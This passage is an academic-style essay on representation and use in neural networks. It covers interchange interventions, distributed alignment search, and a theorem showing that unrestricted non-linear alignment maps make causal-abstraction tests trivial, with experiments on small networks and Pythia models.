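The philosopher Nicholas Shea made use central to his 2018 theory of representation. He accepts that a state correlates with many things, but holds that its content comes only from the correlations that help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. For example, the brain state that makes a frog snap at prey correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Shea requires the correlation to play an "unmediated" role in the explanation, meaning that its explanatory value can't depend on some other correlation. We could argue that catching small dark things helps a frog only because they are usually food, which makes food the better candidate for the state's content.

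What counts as a task depends on the system's history. Replying to critics, Shea argues that stabilising processes, such as natural selection and learning, select for robust outcomes, and that relying on exploitable relations is a good way to achieve them. An untrained network has gone through neither process, so Shea's theory, like Martínez's, distinguishes it from a trained one. But to say which property a trained network's state represents, we still have to find out which information the network exploits.

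Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into tests for language models. Harding's three conditions are that the model's internal states bear information about the property, that the model uses this information to perform its task, and that a state can misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to establish the first condition, but testing the other two requires editing the state.

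Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test for use, we remove part-of-speech information from BERT's states and check whether its classifications get worse. To test for misrepresentation, we edit this one state so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, and check whether the classification improves. Both edits must leave every other property unchanged. If an edit meant to remove information about singular and plural also scrambles the grammatical structure, a drop in performance doesn't show that BERT was using that information.

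We can't directly observe which property an edited state conveys to the later layers, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An edit removes information about a property if it makes every plausible probe's predictions of that property less certain. If the later layers are linear, for example, the probes should be too. Harding leaves open how to decide in general which probes are plausible.

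The test depends on which decoders we allow. Suppose we allowed any decoder at all, and the property is input-fixed. Then for any edited state, some decoder reads every real state correctly and also reads the edited state with complete confidence, because nothing constrains its output on a state that no input produces. No edit could make all the decoders less certain, so the test could never show that the network uses such a property.

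Pohl and colleagues call use "functionality" in their framework and hold that it must be judged causally. In their apple example, activity from the area that represents ripeness might spill over into a neighbouring area. The neighbour would then carry information about ripeness and predict whether the person eats the apple, but play no part in the decision. Measures of shared information can't rule this out, since an unrecorded area could always explain the correlation. The best evidence comes from changing the neural response while keeping the stimulus and task the same. In one experiment they cite, stimulating neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion biased the reported direction towards it.

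### Swapping part of a state

Such experiments are much easier on artificial networks, where we can set any number in any layer to any value. In a common design, the interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces part of a layer's state with the values that part takes on another input, called the source. The network then finishes its computation, and the experimenter compares its output with what a proposed algorithm would give if we replaced one of its variables in the same way.

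Consider a task with two pairs of pictures, in which the answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two circuits for this task, which we can treat as small networks. (This is Atticus Geiger, not the Geiger who reviewed the information plane.)

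- The comparing network has a layer with two numbers, which show whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches. The next layer outputs 1 if the two numbers are equal.
- The copying network has a layer whose first number shows whether the first pair matches, and whose second number is already the final answer. The next layer copies the second number.

The two layer states can each be computed from the other, so they carry the same information about any variable. In both networks, a probe can decode from the first number whether the first pair matches.

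Now let the base be an input where only the first pair matches, and let the source be an input where only the second pair matches. We replace the first number in the base run with its value from the source. The algorithm takes "no match" for the first pair from the source and "no match" for the second pair from the base, so it predicts the answer 1.

| Network | Base state | Source state | State after the swap | Output |
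|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Copying | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which a network agrees with the algorithm. The comparing network agrees on every possible swap. The copying network never uses its first number, so it agrees only when the swap makes no difference to the algorithm, which is half the time if all cases are equally common. This accuracy therefore distinguishes the two networks, which no measure of information could do.

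Real networks rarely keep a variable in a single unit. Atticus Geiger and others therefore developed distributed alignment search, which uses an alignment map to translate the layer state into a new list of numbers and assigns some of those numbers to each variable in the algorithm. The map must be invertible so that the experimenter can swap numbers in the new list, translate the result back into a layer state, and let the network continue. Training adjusts the map, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's predictions. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the picture-pair task, no set of units matched the algorithm's variables, but sets of numbers in the rotated layer state did.

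An alignment map can also make the copying network pass the test for using its first number, although the network only copies the second. Suppose the map keeps the first number and replaces the second with 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 if they aren't. The base state (1, 0) stays (1, 0), and the source state (0, 0) becomes (0, 1). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (0, 0), which the inverse map turns into (0, 1). The network then outputs 1, which matches the algorithm's output. The two outputs match for every swap.

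No linear map can do this. With a linear map, reversing a swap reverses its effect on the state. But when the base answer is 1, the swap has to change it to 0 whether the first number goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the same trick works for almost any network. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

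1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer is injective.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, there is some state from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

The second condition is the one that makes information-only criteria trivial. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds for transformers with random weights, and the proof described earlier extends this result to training. The third condition can fail in a language model because its vocabulary may include words that no state makes the most likely next word, but this seems rare in practice.

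The proof constructs the map as a kind of lookup table. Only countably many layer states can occur, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can send each state to a list of numbers, each of which identifies the state on its own. Since the layer is injective, each number also identifies the input, and so determines the value of the variable it stands for.

Swapping one number then produces a mixed list that never occurs in an ordinary run. The swapped-in number identifies the source and the others identify the base, so together they determine the answer the algorithm would give. The map can translate the mixed list back into any unused state. By the third condition, some state makes the network give that answer. Because the network is continuous, all the states in a region around it give the same answer, so there are enough for every mixed list to have its own.

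The map therefore carries out the algorithm, computing the right answer and choosing a state that makes the network produce it. The network provides different states for different inputs and a way to produce each answer, and neither depends on how the network solves the task.

The theorem needs the fifth condition because the map has no effect when there is no swap. Translating a state and then translating it back returns the same state, so the network gives its own answer, and that answer has to match the algorithm's. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to untrained networks, and the evidence about them comes from experiments.

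### What happens when researchers train the maps

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest picks out units without changing them. The linear maps are rotations, possibly combined with reflections. The non-linear maps are reversible neural networks, which can be made more complex by adding layers or units.

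Their first network had three layers of 16 units and solved a numerical version of the picture-pair task with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, alignment with the algorithm that checks both pairs was much weaker at the third layer than at the earlier ones. With a non-linear map, it was nearly perfect at every layer. A researcher using linear maps would have concluded that the network keeps the algorithm's variables in its early layers, but the non-linear result doesn't support that conclusion.

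They then aligned the same algorithm with an untrained copy of the network. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high accuracy.

A third experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The networks had to decide whether (A and B) or (B and C) is true, where A, B and C are each a claim that two lists of numbers are equal. One algorithm works out "A and B" and "B and C" separately and then combines them. The other works out "A or C" and then checks whether B is also true. Both always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to follow the second algorithm. The table shows the accuracy of swaps in that layer.

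| Network trained to follow | Map | Aligned with the first algorithm | Aligned with the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| First algorithm | Non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Second algorithm | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Second algorithm | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

Linear maps picked the right algorithm both times. Non-linear maps could hardly tell the two apart.

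The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. It answers B in the first case and A in the second.

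Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training left the states of these small models pointing in similar directions, which makes the states harder for the map to separate.

A model that can't do the task can still score 100%, because the score counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map determines the state. In effect, training the map teaches it to do the task, and the language model is used to produce the output. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's error barely changed for thousands of training steps, then dropped suddenly.

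In the 410-million-parameter model, which started to learn the task around step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. The complexity of the map needed for alignment therefore depends on training, much as the ease of reading a property with a probe does.

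The method also fails in some cases. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm for the picture-pair task whose only variable was a copy of the first picture. With every kind of map, swaps matched the algorithm only about half the time, no better than guessing, although the theorem implies that a suitable map should exist. The non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on its training data when it had only 1,000 examples to fit, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million. They found no two inputs with the same state, so the map was probably too small to represent the function the proof requires. They also repeated the language experiment on five more versions of the 410-million-parameter model, and in one of them even a complex map gave no alignment.

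### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Linear maps gave the right result on the two networks with known algorithms, and they fail on the copying network. Another reason to prefer them is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the state, so they can easily use a variable that lies along a direction in it.

But some networks don't store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but that may be partly because most studies assume linear maps from the start.

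Researchers who restrict the maps also can't use the results as evidence for the restriction. Sutter and colleagues admit that their language experiments incline them to believe that models store variables linearly, because the linear maps' scores tracked the model's performance, but they couldn't turn this into an argument. In some cases the linear maps also scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. The researchers advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to expect linearly stored variables, and otherwise accepting some trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy. They found no principled way to set this trade-off, a problem also left unsolved in the debate over how powerful a probe should be.

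### Asking for more than control

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem's conclusion. The theorem belongs to a long line of "triviality arguments" in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping between physical states and computational ones, implementation is far too easy. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new theorem is stronger because it applies even with this requirement.

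For Geiger and colleagues, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a simplified causal description of the system after some translation of its variables. The translation gives us control over the system. In the copying network, we know which change has the same effect as setting the algorithm's variable for the first pair to "no match", and we can make that change without disturbing the variable for the second pair. Geiger and colleagues think it is hard to see what more to demand for anyone who only wants to predict and control one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs. So they keep the definition and allow any translation, which means that every network meeting the conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

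They argue that not every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. We usually see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds at the picture-pair task with shapes and faces. If she compares the two pairs as the algorithm does, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If she used a lookup table instead, we would have no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

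Geiger and colleagues hold that the parts of a network get their content from the variables they correspond to, given that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. A state therefore has more contents when we allow more translations. In the copying network, the variable for the second pair doesn't correspond to any single number. It exists only as a set of operations we could perform on the network, and Geiger and colleagues accept that a representation might be this abstract.

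Misrepresentation, Harding's third condition, runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose a network solves the picture-pair task except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But another algorithm, which includes the mistake as a special rule, describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network never misrepresents anything. To count the error as an error, we have to prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate description, and Geiger and colleagues accept that causal fit cannot justify this preference.

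They also claim that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn, even with reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first picture, but non-linear maps aligned the other algorithms almost perfectly. The problem remains even when a map is hard to find.

Testing whether the maps generalise is a more promising safeguard, and one of the language experiments does this. In the main experiment, the maps were tested on new sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. So testing a non-linear map on unseen names can distinguish a trained network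 from an untrained one.

### Whether use solves the problem

A test of use can show things that no measure of information can. If we decide in advance which parts of a state to swap, or which maps to allow, the result depends on how the network computes its output, so the comparing and copying networks give different results.

The test becomes trivial again if we allow any map. In a network that passes everything through one layer at a time, swapping the whole layer state always gives the source's output, whatever the network represents. An informative experiment has to swap only part of the state, and the map determines what counts as a part. An injective state contains all the information needed to compute any variable, so we can find a part for any variable with a sufficiently flexible map. Adding a test of use therefore still leaves us to choose the map. As in probing, we can limit the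 map's complexity, measure how much complexity it needs, or test it on new cases.

Testing on new cases seems the best of these, because it doesn't require us to know beforehand how a network stores its variables. Geiger and colleagues expect linear maps won't always be enough, and cite 2026 work on the more complicated shapes of models' representations. But researchers still have to choose how much the new cases should differ from the old ones. The same kind of map on the same untrained model scored 100% on new sentences with familiar names and failed on sentences with unfamiliar names.
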